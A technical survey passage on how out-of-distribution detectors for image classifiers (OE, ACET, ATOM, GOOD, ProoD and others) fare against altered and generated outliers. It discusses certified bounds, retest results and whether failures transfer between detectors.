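An adversarial AUC of 3.7% means an altered house number was rated more in-distribution than a random CIFAR-10 photograph about 96% of the time. OE did slightly worse than the plain classifier on altered CIFAR-100 pictures and house numbers, so training on outliers gave it no protection there.

CEDA resisted altered pictures somewhat better than OE, although the two perform almost equally well on unaltered ones. Part of this gap may arise because the search missed altered pictures that would fool CEDA. In their digit experiments, Bitterwolf and colleagues also started searches from pictures they had altered to fool other detectors. Without these extra starting points, CEDA looked much more resistant than it was.

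The collapse also occurs when the limit is on the total change to a picture rather than on the change to each pixel. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, limited the total change to a Euclidean length of 1, which would be about 0.018 per pixel value if spread evenly over a CIFAR picture. OE's mean AUC over several outlier sets fell from 96.5% to 8.7%, and ACET's from 94.7% to 81.9%.

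Ordinary image damage can also make a detector accept an outlier. Chen, Li and colleagues (*ATOM*, 2020) made 75 damaged copies of each outlier, using fifteen types of damage at five severities, and kept the copy with the highest confidence score. With CIFAR-10, OE accepted 3.7% of the original outliers and 56.3% of the chosen copies. With CIFAR-100, the rate rose from 49.2% to almost 100%. Because these rates are for the worst of 75 copies, OE would accept a smaller share of damaged images in ordinary use. But such copies are far easier to obtain than outliers altered by a search that uses the network's internal workings.

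### Training on altered outliers

A natural remedy is to show the network altered outliers during training. ACET, which Hein and colleagues proposed together with CEDA, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{\|u-x'\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L_{\text{out}}(u)\Big]$$

Here $L_{\text{out}}$ is a penalty for confidence, such as the one in CEDA or OE. Without the inner maximum, the formula is ordinary outlier exposure. Each training step searches for the alteration of each training outlier that most raises the penalty, then adjusts the network to lower the penalty on the altered pictures. The search has to be repeated at every step because each adjustment changes which alterations raise the penalty most.

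Bitterwolf and colleagues got much better results from ACET by replacing the original noise images with Tiny Images, and using OE's penalty improved them further. The table above shows their version, which had an AUC of 88.0% on altered house numbers, compared with 3.7% for OE.

ALOE, another early defence, also alters the in-distribution training images to make the correct class as unlikely as possible. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection in Neural Networks* by lowering the scores of in-distribution images as well as raising those of outliers, so their results are not comparable with adversarial AUCs. With CIFAR-10 and a limit of 1/255, the attack raised OE's acceptance rate from 4.5% to almost 100%, and ALOE's from 5.5% to 54.0%. A variant that altered only the in-distribution images during training accepted 88.9%, so most of ALOE's advantage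 came from altering the outliers.

The same experiments included a traffic-sign classifier, for which scenes and textures should be easy to reject as outliers. OE accepted only 0.02% of them unaltered, but 25.9% when pixel values could change by up to 1/255 and 96.8% when they could change by up to 2/255. ALOE accepted 4.0% at the larger limit. A small change can therefore make OE accept even outliers that look nothing like the in-distribution data.

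### Choosing which outliers to alter

ATOM combines training on altered outliers with a method for choosing them. Most pictures in a large collection are easy to reject, so a random sample contains few that would change the detector much. For each pass over the training data, ATOM draws 400,000 candidates, scores them with the current network and sorts them from most to least in-distribution. For CIFAR-10, it skips the first 50,000 and trains on the next 100,000. It alters half of the outliers in each batch and leaves the rest unchanged to preserve performance on ordinary outliers. It labels them all as a background class.

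Chen and colleagues skipped the training outliers that the detector gets most wrong, probably because some of the highest-scoring ones show in-distribution classes. They chose how many to skip by testing on held-out Tiny Images, and for CIFAR-100 they skipped half of the candidates.

In the original tests, ATOM accepted 20.6% of altered outliers on average over six sets, compared with 74.5% for ACET and 99.9% for OE. Training ATOM on random outliers instead of hard ones raised its rate by about 24 points, and leaving out the alterations raised it by about 79 points, to the same level as OE. So hard outliers made training on alterations more effective but did not provide resistance on their own. All these figures depend on how well the search for alterations worked, and a later retest found that it had missed a great deal.

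### GOOD: a bound that passes through the layers

GOOD, which Bitterwolf and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains against a proven upper limit on the score, so it does not rely on a search. It computes this limit by replacing each pixel value with an interval and working out, layer by layer, how much the values inside the network could change.

Suppose that two pixel values $a$ and $b$ are both 0.50 and may change by 0.01, and that a unit in the first layer computes $2a-3b+1$. Its highest possible value combines the highest $a$ with the lowest $b$, which gives $2(0.51)-3(0.49)+1=0.55$. Its lowest is $2(0.49)-3(0.51)+1=0.45$. In general, for a layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$, followed by a ReLU $\sigma$, the upper limits are

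$$\overline{h}_{k}=\sigma\big(\max(W,0)\,\overline{h}_{k-1}+\min(W,0)\,\underline{h}_{k-1}+b\big)$$

where $\overline{h}_{k-1}$ and $\underline{h}_{k-1}$ are the upper and lower limits from the layer before. Swapping these two gives the lower limits. This technique is called interval bound propagation.

At the last layer, GOOD computes an upper limit $\overline{\Delta}_{kl}$ on how far the logit of class $k$ can exceed that of class $l$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{z_k}$ then gives a limit on the confidence of every altered version:

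$$\max_k p_k(x')\;\le\;\max_k\frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-\overline{\Delta}_{kl}}}$$

With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence cannot exceed $1/(1+9e^{-1})$, or about 23%. Training reduces these differences on the training outliers. For the chimpanzee, the resulting limit on confidence was 22.7%, compared with 10% for complete uncertainty.

The limits are valid but can be loose, because interval arithmetic ignores how the numbers depend on each other. For example, if two units both output the same pixel value, their difference is always zero. But if the pixel can lie anywhere from 0.49 to 0.51, interval arithmetic allows a difference of up to 0.02 in either direction. This looseness builds up from layer to layer, so GOOD needs fairly shallow networks. Its CIFAR-10 networks reached about 90% accuracy, compared with about 95% for the deeper networks that others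 use.

Strengthening GOOD's guarantee can also worsen its performance on unaltered pictures. GOOD100 applies the bound to every training outlier, including those that show in-distribution classes, so it also lowers confidence on real in-distribution images. GOOD80 applies the bound only to the 80% of outliers in each batch with the lowest bounds and uses an ordinary penalty on the rest. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) tested both published CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-100 outliers. GOOD100 had a guaranteed AUC of 54.5% and an ordinary AUC of 70.7%, compared with 42.5% and 87.2% for GOOD80.

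The method works much better when the two kinds of image are easy to tell apart. With house numbers as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers, GOOD100 had a guaranteed AUC of 98.1% for changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value, while a search for harmful changes lowered OE's AUC to 62.5%. For handwritten letters shown to a digit classifier, GOOD100's guaranteed AUC was only 3.3%, although its AUC on unaltered letters was 99.0%. Changes there could reach 0.3 per pixel value, enough to alter a letter visibly. A search lowered the AUC only to 53.8%, so the true worst case lies between 3.3% and 53.8%.

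### ProoD: certifying only the discriminator

ProoD, the detector that Meinke and colleagues proposed, avoids the need to certify a whole classifier. It joins an ordinary classifier to a small binary discriminator through the formula for the ideal OE prediction in the previous section:

$$p(k\mid x)=p(i\mid x)\,p(k\mid x,i)+\frac{1-p(i\mid x)}{K}$$

The discriminator supplies $p(i\mid x)$, the probability that $x$ is in-distribution, and the classifier supplies $p(k\mid x,i)$.

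To limit the confidence, allow for the worst possible classifier output, $p(k\mid x,i)=1$:

$$p(k\mid x)\;\le\;p(i\mid x)+\frac{1-p(i\mid x)}{K}\;=\;\frac{1}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,p(i\mid x)$$

The right-hand side increases with $p(i\mid x)$. Taking the maximum over all altered versions $x'$ of $x$ therefore gives

$$\max_{x'}\,p(k\mid x')\;\le\;\frac{1}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\max_{x'}\,p(i\mid x')$$

This limit does not depend on the classifier. If there are ten classes and interval bounds show that $p(i\mid x')$ cannot exceed 0.3, the confidence cannot exceed $0.1+0.9\times0.3=0.37$, even if the altered picture completely fools the classifier.

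Meinke and colleagues first train the discriminator, a shallow network. Its loss uses the ordinary output for in-distribution images and the upper limit for training outliers. They then freeze the discriminator and train the classifier with the OE loss on the combined output. The classifier can be any depth, so ProoD matches OE's accuracy, about 95% on CIFAR-10. The classifier detects most unaltered outliers, and the discriminator limits the combined confidence when an altered outlier fools the classifier.

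The discriminator alone underestimates the probability that an image is in-distribution, because it is trained as if in-distribution images and worst-case outliers were equally common. Meinke and colleagues correct for this by adding a constant $\Delta$ to its output before converting it to a probability, which multiplies the odds of "in-distribution" by $e^\Delta$. They chose $\Delta$ by measuring AUCs on held-out pictures of the same kind as the training outliers. Among the values that beat OE on unaltered pictures, they took the one with the highest guaranteed AUC. If none beat OE, they took the one with the highest ordinary AUC. For CIFAR-10, they chose $\Delta=3$.

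ProoD also avoids the arbitrarily high confidence that Hein and colleagues proved ReLU networks can have far from the training data. The discriminator's last layer has only negative weights. When an input is multiplied by ever larger factors, the units feeding that layer either stay constant or grow, since a ReLU output cannot be negative. If at least one of them grows, the discriminator's output falls without limit, $p(i\mid x)$ approaches zero and the confidence approaches $1/K$. This result is separate from the guarantee for small alterations.

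### The retest of ACET and ATOM

Meinke and colleagues compared these defences using a stronger combination of searches. They started from several versions of each picture, including one with reduced contrast, because the score might be flat around some versions but not others. They also added a search that only compares scores, so it doesn't need a slope. The table gives the results with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, OpenImages as the training outliers and a limit of 0.01.

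| Detector | Accuracy | SVHN, ordinary AUC | SVHN, adversarial AUC | SVHN, guaranteed AUC | CIFAR-100, adversarial AUC | CIFAR-100, guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0% |
| ACET | 93.4% | 99.3% | 4.6% | 0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| ATOM | 93.6% | 94.4% | 24.1% | 0% | 21.7% | 0% |
| GOOD80 | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% | 57.1% | 47.1% |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | not a classifier | 72.6% | 66.4% | 65.6% | 57.8% | 57.1% |
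| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% | 46.8% | 46.1% |

On house numbers, ProoD's guaranteed AUC was 53.3%, higher than the adversarial AUCs of ACET and ATOM. A better search could not reverse that order for these models, because it could only lower an adversarial AUC. On computer-generated smooth noise, however, ProoD's guaranteed AUC was 38.2%, while ATOM's adversarial AUC was 73.2%.

ProoD's adversarial AUC was within 1.4 points of its guaranteed AUC on every outlier set in the main comparison, which also shows that the search came close to finding the worst case. For GOOD80 on house numbers, the two AUCs were 33 points apart, and the true worst-case AUC could be anywhere between them.

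Meinke and colleagues retrained the ACET and ATOM models in the table, using Chen and colleagues' code but their own network architecture, limit and training outliers. They had first tested the models that Chen and colleagues published, which were trained with Tiny Images as outliers and meant to withstand changes of 8/255, about three times the limit in the retest. The published CIFAR-10 version of ATOM had an adversarial AUC of 8.6% on house numbers, and neither published CIFAR-100 model exceeded 0.2%.

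The original evaluation had given ATOM an average adversarial AUC of 88.9% over six outlier sets that included house numbers. The AUC for house numbers must therefore have been at least 33%, even if the other five were all 100%. The later search found high-scoring alterations that the earlier search had missed, even though the later one was limited to smaller changes than the model's training had covered. Meinke and colleagues attribute the difficulty of such tests to flat scores. Training on altered outliers makes the scores flatter, because it rewards the network for keeping its score constant around an outlier.

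Meinke and colleagues write that the published models do even worse than the retrained ones, but in their own results the published CIFAR-10 version of ACET is an exception. It kept an adversarial AUC of 87.6% on house numbers, close to the 88.0% in Bitterwolf and colleagues' 2020 test. The 4.6% in the table comes from one retrained model, so it does not show that ACET always fails.

The training procedure seems to be unreliable. Meinke and colleagues report that detectors trained with ACET and ATOM sometimes had almost no resistance to altered outliers. Augustin and colleagues had the same problem with ACET on a larger network for CIFAR-10, and suspected that the search inside the training loop had stopped working. That would explain the low resistance, since a network trained only on weak alterations need not become resistant to strong ones.

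Even a successful model can perform very unevenly across different sets of outliers. The retrained CIFAR-10 version of ATOM had an adversarial AUC of 98.8% on one set of scenes (iSUN) but 22.3% on new OpenImages pictures, which come from the same collection as its training outliers. Without a useful bound, there is no way to tell whether the model resists some kinds of picture much better than others or the search for adversarial changes failed on the scenes.

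With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, retrained ATOM kept an AUC of 67.0% on altered house numbers, far above ProoD's guaranteed 19.7%, but its classification accuracy was 68.3%, nine points below OE's. ProoD did better on larger images. For the classifier of nine groups of ImageNet animals, its guaranteed AUC was 57.5% on flowers and 67.4% on aircraft, while OE's adversarial AUC was below 1% on both. ACET and ATOM needed too much computation to train at that size.

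ProoD's guarantee also extends beyond the limit used in training. When Meinke and colleagues raised the limit from 0.01 to 8/255, the guaranteed AUC of the CIFAR-10 model on CIFAR-100 outliers fell only from 46.1% to 39.2%. The adversarial AUCs of the retrained ACET and ATOM models fell to about 1%.

### Why the guarantees fail at the usual threshold

At the usual threshold, ProoD rejects almost none of the altered house numbers, despite its guaranteed AUC of 53.3%. The search found an accepted version of essentially all 1,000 house numbers in the test, although ProoD accepted only 9.1% of them unaltered. The proven upper limit on the acceptance rate was 100%, so the proof did not guarantee that ProoD would reject any of them.

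The two measures can differ this much because they compare outliers with different in-distribution images. Suppose every altered outlier scores halfway up the ranking of in-distribution images. Half of the in-distribution images outscore each outlier, so the AUC is 50%. But the FPR95 threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images, so it is far below the halfway point. Every altered outlier scores above it, and FPR95 is 100%. For a useful bound on FPR95, the highest possible score of many outliers would have to be below this threshold.

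The shift $\Delta$ makes this harder. Suppose the discriminator's original limit for an outlier is $p(i\mid x')\le0.3$, or odds of about 0.43. A shift of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20, so the limit rises to 0.90 and the confidence could be as high as 91%. Many ambiguous in-distribution images receive lower confidence than that. A smaller shift would give a stronger guarantee, but it would also give the cautious discriminator more influence on unaltered images, which it separates poorly.

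Results for the discriminator on its own show how poor that trade is. It provably accepted at most 84.9% of altered house numbers, somewhat better than the 95% for a score that ignores the picture, but it accepted 76.9% of them even unaltered. For GOOD80, the search found accepted versions of only 48.8% of the house numbers, but the proven limit was still 100%. Meinke and colleagues conclude that no current method, including their own, can give non-trivial bounds on the worst-case false positive rate.

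### Are the altered pictures shared?

The retest used the same 1,000 pictures of house numbers for every detector. For each of OE, ACET, ATOM and ProoD, the search found an altered version that the detector accepted for at least 99.8% of the pictures. Nearly all the same pictures can therefore be altered to fool all four detectors, though the altered versions that work may differ between detectors.

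Bitterwolf and colleagues altered the chimpanzee picture to fool OE, and CCU was also overconfident on the altered picture, while ACET and GOOD80 were not. This is a small piece of evidence that alterations made against one detector can transfer to another. In their digit experiments, pictures altered against other detectors were better starting points for the search against CEDA. This also suggests transfer, but less strongly, because the search then changed those pictures further.

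### Later work

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, reviewed ALOE, ATOM and several newer defences and concluded that there was still no comprehensive defence against unknown and adaptive attacks. In their own experiments, they altered in-distribution images to fool the classifier, which is a different problem from altered outliers.

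More recent defences change either the training outliers, as *RODEO* (2025) does, or the score. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026), Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio still describe leading detectors as highly susceptible to altered inputs. Their method scores many noisy copies of each input and uses the median and spread of the scores, with no retraining. They report gains of up to 40 AUC points over earlier methods, but adding more noise improves resistance and worsens performance on unaltered pictures.

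## Outliers generated to be accepted, and whether they fool other detectors

A limit of 0.01 on the change to each pixel value excludes most of the ways in which two pictures of the same kind of thing normally differ. Tilting a house number by ten degrees or photographing it in the evening changes many pixels by far more than that. Yoon and colleagues therefore searched larger, more ordinary changes for the outliers that each detector rates most in-distribution. OE's AUC on house numbers fell from 99.7% to 75.1% when the search could rotate, move and stretch real pictures, and to 62.0% when it could generate new ones. They also tested each detector on the outliers found with the others, which directly tests whether detectors accept the same pictures. Outliers that fooled one detector were more likely to fool similar detectors, but the similar outlier-trained detectors had also seen the same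 training outliers.

### Three ways to vary an outlier

Each search covers the pictures that a function $g$ can produce from a short list of numbers $z$, called a code. Yoon and colleagues call this set of pictures a variation model and built three kinds.

The geometric model uses five numbers to rotate a real outlier by up to 45 degrees, shift it by up to ten pixels horizontally and vertically, slant it by up to 30 degrees and scale it by a factor between 0.9 and 1.5. The colour model uses four, for brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Neither model changes what the picture shows, since a tilted green 7 is still a house number. The ranges, which the researchers set by hand, are wide. At the original scale, a ten-pixel shift pushes nearly a third of a 32-pixel picture out of the frame, so some pictures are less natural than the description suggests.

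The third model uses StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator turns random codes into pictures, and a second network learns to tell those pictures from real ones, which pushes the generator to make them more realistic. Yoon and colleagues trained one generator for house numbers and another for CelebA faces. Each code is a point on the surface of a sphere in 64 dimensions, and pictures from randomly chosen codes looked almost the same as real ones. The search does not start from a real picture, so it can combine digits, colours and backgrounds that never occur together in the real data.

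A pixel attack on a CIFAR-sized image can change 3,072 numbers slightly, whereas the search can make large changes to the four to 64 numbers these models have.

### Why sampling finds failures that local search misses

The aim is to find the code whose picture has the highest confidence score, $s(g(z))$. Yoon and colleagues use only the score, without looking inside the detector. A simple method, coordinate descent, changes one number in the code at a time and keeps changes that raise the score. It stops when no single change helps, even if a code further away has a much higher score.

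Suppose an image of a house number scores −3 on a scale where in-distribution images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Tilting or shifting the image alone lowers its score to −4, but doing both raises it to 0.5. A search that makes one change at a time and accepts only improvements stays at −3, because either change alone lowers the score.

The alternative is to draw codes at random from a distribution that favours high scores:

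$$\pi(z)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\left(\frac{s(g(z))}{T}\right)$$

Here $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and the temperature $T$ controls how strongly the probability concentrates on high scores. As $T$ approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring pictures. Yoon and colleagues put every detector's scores on the standardised scale and set $T=1$, so each extra standard deviation in score makes a code about 2.7 times as likely.

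They sampled from this distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. At each step, the algorithm proposes a new code $z'$ by adding small random numbers to the current one, and moves there with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\;\exp\!\left(\frac{s(g(z'))-s(g(z))}{T}\right)\right\}$$

It always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a worse picture. In the example, it would accept the step from −3 to −4 with a probability of $e^{-1}$, or 37%, and then always accept the step up to 0.5. (The paper's appendix prints the rule with the opposite sign, which would steer the search towards rejected outliers. This is presumably a misprint.)

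Yoon and colleagues ran 5,000 sequences of codes, called chains, for 2,000 steps each and kept the highest-scoring picture from each. On geometric changes to house numbers, coordinate descent got stuck in places that sampling escaped. They saw the same pattern with many detectors, probably because small changes to a code can make the score rise and fall many times.

A chain of this kind eventually visits every region, but it may not find the highest score in 2,000 steps. In the 64-number code, a typical proposal changes each number by about 0.1, which adds up to a distance of about 0.8 on a sphere of radius 1. Steps this large let the chain jump between quite different pictures but are poor for fine adjustment. Following the slope of the score from the best picture in each chain might well raise the score further.

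The method also needs a lot of computation. A single AUC requires about ten million scores. Computing them would take OE about half an hour and CSI, a detector that learns features from unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, about three days at the speeds Yoon and colleagues measured on one graphics processor.

The search was first tested on three detectors with a known weakness, to check that it finds real weaknesses. These detectors model in-distribution images directly and tend to accept blurred or nearly uniform pictures. As expected, the search found very blurred pictures with large areas of a single colour.

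### How far the scores fall

The table shows results with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and house numbers as the outliers. ROWL combines several background classes with training on altered images. The GOOD model is GOOD80, and CSI is the only detector in the table trained without outliers. The second column gives the AUC after a search over pixel changes of up to 0.01.

| Detector | Unaltered | Pixel changes | Geometric changes | Colour changes | Generated | Generated outliers accepted, at least |
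|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 99.7% | 56.6% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% | 35% |
| CEDA | 98.7% | 69.0% | 63.6% | 91.2% | 43.5% | 54% |
| ACET | 96.6% | 90.5% | 75.3% | 86.8% | 42.5% | 55% |
| GOOD80 | 94.3% | 71.4% | 56.5% | 66.4% | 51.5% | 46% |
| ATOM | 99.6% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 97.4% | 61.6% | 35% |
| ROWL | 99.7% | 87.5% | 67.5% | 96.9% | 65.9% | 31% |
| CSI | 99.8% | 63.0% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% | 6% |

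The last column follows from the AUC. At the FPR95 threshold, every rejected outlier scores below at least 95% of in-distribution images. If a detector rejects a share $r$ of the outliers, those outliers alone contribute at least $0.95r$ to the AUC, so

$$\text{FPR95}\;\ge\;1-\frac{\text{AUC}}{0.95}$$

For OE, this share is at least $1-0.620/0.95$, or 35%, and could be much higher. These are the best pictures from 5,000 separate searches, so the figure does not estimate how many randomly generated house numbers OE would accept.

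All six outlier-trained detectors fell below 66% on generated house numbers, and CEDA and ACET did worse than chance. Colour changes did much less damage, except to GOOD80.

Resistance to small pixel changes did not carry over to geometric ones. ACET, which trains on outliers altered within a pixel limit, had almost the same AUC as OE after geometric changes and did far worse than OE on generated house numbers. GOOD80, whose training limits the score of every slightly altered outlier, had the lowest AUC of the seven detectors after geometric changes. Yoon and colleagues conclude that robustness to one kind of change does not guarantee robustness to another. They also cite CEDA as an example, but CEDA trains on unaltered outliers, so ACET and GOOD80 are better evidence.

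ATOM kept the highest AUC of the outlier-trained detectors after geometric changes, at 90.8% for house numbers and 86.7% for faces. Its training combines hard outliers with altered ones, but the comparison cannot show whether either kind helped. Yoon and colleagues suggest that CSI resisted geometric and colour changes because it learned to handle similar ones in training.

The pixel-change column overstates the detectors' robustness because the pixel-change search had no access to their internal workings. ATOM kept an AUC of 99.2% under this search, but a stronger search by Meinke and colleagues reduced the published ATOM model's AUC to 8.6%. The other searches also lacked this access, so they may have missed failures too.

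The AUCs for generated house numbers reflect both the use of a generator instead of a camera and the search that selected the pictures for high scores. An AUC for pictures from randomly chosen codes would separate these effects, but the main results don't include one. The search is more likely to have caused most of the fall in AUC, since pictures from random codes look almost real, but detectors can respond to traces of a generator that people don't notice.

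On generated faces, OE's AUC fell from 99.2% to 73.6%, a smaller drop than on house numbers. CSI's fell from 89.0% to 48.4%, below all six outlier-trained detectors. So CSI's advantage on generated house numbers does not hold for generated outliers in general.

Simple geometric changes could also lower a detector's AUC more than a generator did. CEDA's AUC was 34.3% on geometrically altered faces and 63.6% on generated ones, and ROWL's was 37.4% and 55.9%, respectively. The difference might come from the search, since 2,000 steps cover a five-dimensional space much more thoroughly than a 64-dimensional one.

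### The highest-scoring outlier

An AUC averages over all the outliers, so Yoon and colleagues also report how the highest-scoring outlier ranks among the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For OE, 1,774 of these images scored higher than the top-scoring generated house number. A threshold that rejects that house number would also reject the other 8,226 images, about 82% of the in-distribution test set.

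The next table converts the ranks of the worst outliers into the share of CIFAR-10 images that each detector would have to reject.

| Detector | Real house numbers | Generated house numbers | Real faces | Generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 44% | 82% | 48% | 81% |
| CEDA | 67% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| ACET | 66% | 87% | 52% | 71% |
| GOOD80 | 79% | 84% | 64% | 83% |
| ATOM | 38% | 85% | 25% | 88% |
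| ROWL | 48% | 97% | 75% | 94% |
| CSI | 18% | 31% | 63% | 68% |

None of the six outlier-trained detectors has a usable threshold that would reject its worst generated outlier. For CEDA, the worst outlier scored at least as high as every CIFAR-10 image in all five runs of the search. The ranks given for generated outliers are averages over those runs, and most are fairly stable. OE's average of 1,774 has a standard error of 102, but ROWL's average of 260 has a standard error of 179.

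A detector can have a better AUC than another but a worse rank. On generated house numbers, ROWL had a slightly higher AUC than OE, but its highest-scoring house number outscored 97% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 82% for OE. ROWL therefore seems to have had a small number of failures that were more severe than OE's.

The real and generated columns are harder to compare because the SVHN test set has about 26,000 pictures, while each run of the generated search scored about two million (1,000 chains of 2,000 steps). The highest of two million scores would usually be higher than the highest of 26,000, even if the generator reproduced SVHN perfectly and the search chose codes at random. The results still show how bad the failures get under a deliberate search, but part of the increase comes from scoring more pictures.

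The gap between the AUC and the worst rank also shows how incomplete the search is. If every chain had found the same highest-scoring picture, 17.7% of CIFAR-10 images would have outscored each chain's result, and OE's AUC would have been 17.7%. It was 62.0%, so most chains ended well short of the worst failure found by other chains. In one case, a real picture scored higher than any generated one. With SNGP, a detector trained without outliers, only eight CIFAR-10 images outscored a real CelebA face, while an average of 13 outscored the worst generated face.

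### Showing one detector's outliers to another

To test transfer, Yoon and colleagues took the outliers found by searching against one detector and scored them with each of the others. They did this for every pair of detectors, once with house numbers and once with faces, and computed an AUC each time. $A_{ij}$ is the AUC of detector $j$ on the outliers found with detector $i$, and it need not equal $A_{ji}$.

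If detector $i$'s outliers fool detector $j$ as badly as outliers found against $j$ itself, then $A_{ij}$ is close to $A_{jj}$. If the effect does not transfer at all, $A_{ij}$ should be close to $j$'s AUC on randomly generated pictures of the same kind. Without the AUC on random pictures, a low $A_{ij}$ could mean that $j$ is bad at detecting generated pictures in general. Yoon and colleagues do not mention such a control.

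Outliers found with one detector fooled other detectors in some cases but not in others. The two they fooled were NAE, an autoencoder, which is a network that tries to reconstruct its input, and MD, which measures distances in a classifier's internal features. Both were already vulnerable to real images of house numbers, where only 11 CIFAR-10 images outscored NAE's worst failure and only 69 outscored MD's. Outliers found with other detectors may fool NAE and MD because these two accept many outliers, and not because their failures resemble those of the other detectors.

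Failures also transferred more easily between detectors built in similar ways. Yoon and colleagues give two examples of such groups. OE, CEDA, ACET and GOOD80 are all classifiers that use the top class probability as the score, while CSI and SSD both learn features without labels and score an input by distances among those features. Failures did not transfer well between strong detectors built on different principles. For example, OE and CSI detected each other's worst cases.

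For house numbers, OE's success at detecting the outliers chosen to fool CSI is better evidence that the two detectors have different weaknesses than CSI's success at detecting those chosen to fool OE. The search for the house numbers that would lower CSI's AUC most still left it at 89.3%. If that search worked reasonably well, house numbers chosen to fool OE could hardly lower CSI's AUC further, so CSI was almost bound to detect them. OE could have done much worse on CSI's outliers, because its AUC on its own worst cases was 62.0%. For faces, CSI's AUC on its own worst cases was 48.4%, so both detectors' results are informative.

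The OE and CSI result is also evidence against the idea that the failures happened because the search mostly produced pictures that really look like CIFAR-10 animals or vehicles. Both detectors should have accepted such pictures.

These results are AUCs, so they do not show how many of the same pictures two detectors accept. To measure that, researchers would need to set a fixed threshold for each detector and count the pictures that both accept.

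The pictures looked different from one detector to the next. ACET tended to accept generated faces with a certain expression, SSD repeatedly accepted pictures of white, blonde women, and MD accepted pictures that were strongly pink or cyan. These are impressions from the highest-scoring examples, without counts. Two detectors could accept most of the same faces but score different ones highest, and the search could miss this overlap because it returns only the highest-scoring picture from each chain.

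### Similar construction or the same training outliers?

Yoon and colleagues attribute the easier transfer to similar inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that determine how a network generalises beyond its training data. But the versions of OE, CEDA, ACET and GOOD80 they used were also all trained on 80 Million Tiny Images. All four detectors may accept a certain kind of house number because that dataset has few pictures like it. The table lists the pairs that Yoon and colleagues discuss.

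| Detectors | Construction | Training outliers | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE, CEDA, ACET and GOOD80 | Similar | The same collection | Easier |
| SSD and CSI | Similar | None | Easier |
| OE and CSI | Different | Only OE used any | Little |

SSD and CSI share failures without sharing training outliers, so similar construction may be enough for failures to transfer. This doesn't settle what caused the transfer among the other four detectors. Failures don't transfer between OE and CSI, but the two differ in both training outliers and construction, so either difference could explain the lack of transfer. The CSI model also differs in having learned without class labels.

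It would also help to compare classifiers built the same way but trained on different outliers. Yoon and colleagues tried to train detectors on other outlier collections but could not match the original performance, so they went back to the published models. The comparison has since become easier because Bitterwolf and colleagues trained OE and several related methods on OpenImages for a 2022 study. Anyone with both sets of models could test whether outliers that fool one version of OE also fool the other.

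The second comparison is between detectors with the same training outliers but different constructions. ATOM might provide one, because Chen and colleagues trained their published CIFAR-10 model on Tiny Images but used a background class for the score. Yoon and colleagues do not discuss whether ATOM fits the pattern. If OE's outliers fooled ATOM much less than CEDA, that would favour construction as the explanation, although ATOM's training on altered outliers would make the result harder to interpret.

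The CEDA, ACET and GOOD80 models also came from the same public code repository, so they may share training choices that have little to do with their methods. Yoon and colleagues took the best-performing OE model from Hendrycks and colleagues' repository. Transfer between OE and the other three is therefore more informative than transfer among those three.

Low resolution could also contribute. All the pictures were 32 by 32 pixels, with the faces shrunk from 140 by 140 crops. At that size a picture loses much of the detail that might distinguish an outlier from an in-distribution image, and detectors that rely on the same few remaining cues may fail together. OE and CSI worked at the same size and still caught each other's worst cases, so low resolution alone does not make every failure transfer. It could still make failures transfer more often between similar detectors, but the experiment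 included no larger pictures for comparison.

During the search, the generator sometimes produced images resembling noise, which Yoon and colleagues could not prevent. Randomly chosen codes did not produce such images, so the codes that do are presumably rare, and the search reaches them because some detectors score the resulting images highly. Yoon and colleagues kept these images in the tests because noise is still an outlier. A detector that accepts one has failed, but that failure is little evidence of how it handles unusual house numbers or faces.

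Noise could make transfer between detectors look stronger or weaker than it is. If searches against two detectors both ended in the same noisy region, the detectors would appear to share a weakness for house numbers when they actually share one for noise. If only one detector accepted noise, the others could easily reject the noisy images counted among its worst cases. The size of the effect is hard to judge without a count of the noisy images for each detector. Recomputing the AUCs without those images would be a simple check.

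### Later tests with generated outliers

Yoon's doctoral thesis, *Energy-Based Probabilistic Models for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), also covers the search. Nobody seems to have published a replication of the transfer experiment.

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, generate outliers without searching against the detector under test. They train a GAN to produce pictures that look like the in-distribution images but belong to none of the classes. One extra term in the training objective rewards visual similarity to the training images, as measured by a pre-trained network. Another rewards disagreement within an ensemble of $M$ separately trained classifiers:

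$$I(x)=H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p^{(m)}(x)\right)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H\big(p^{(m)}(x)\big)$$

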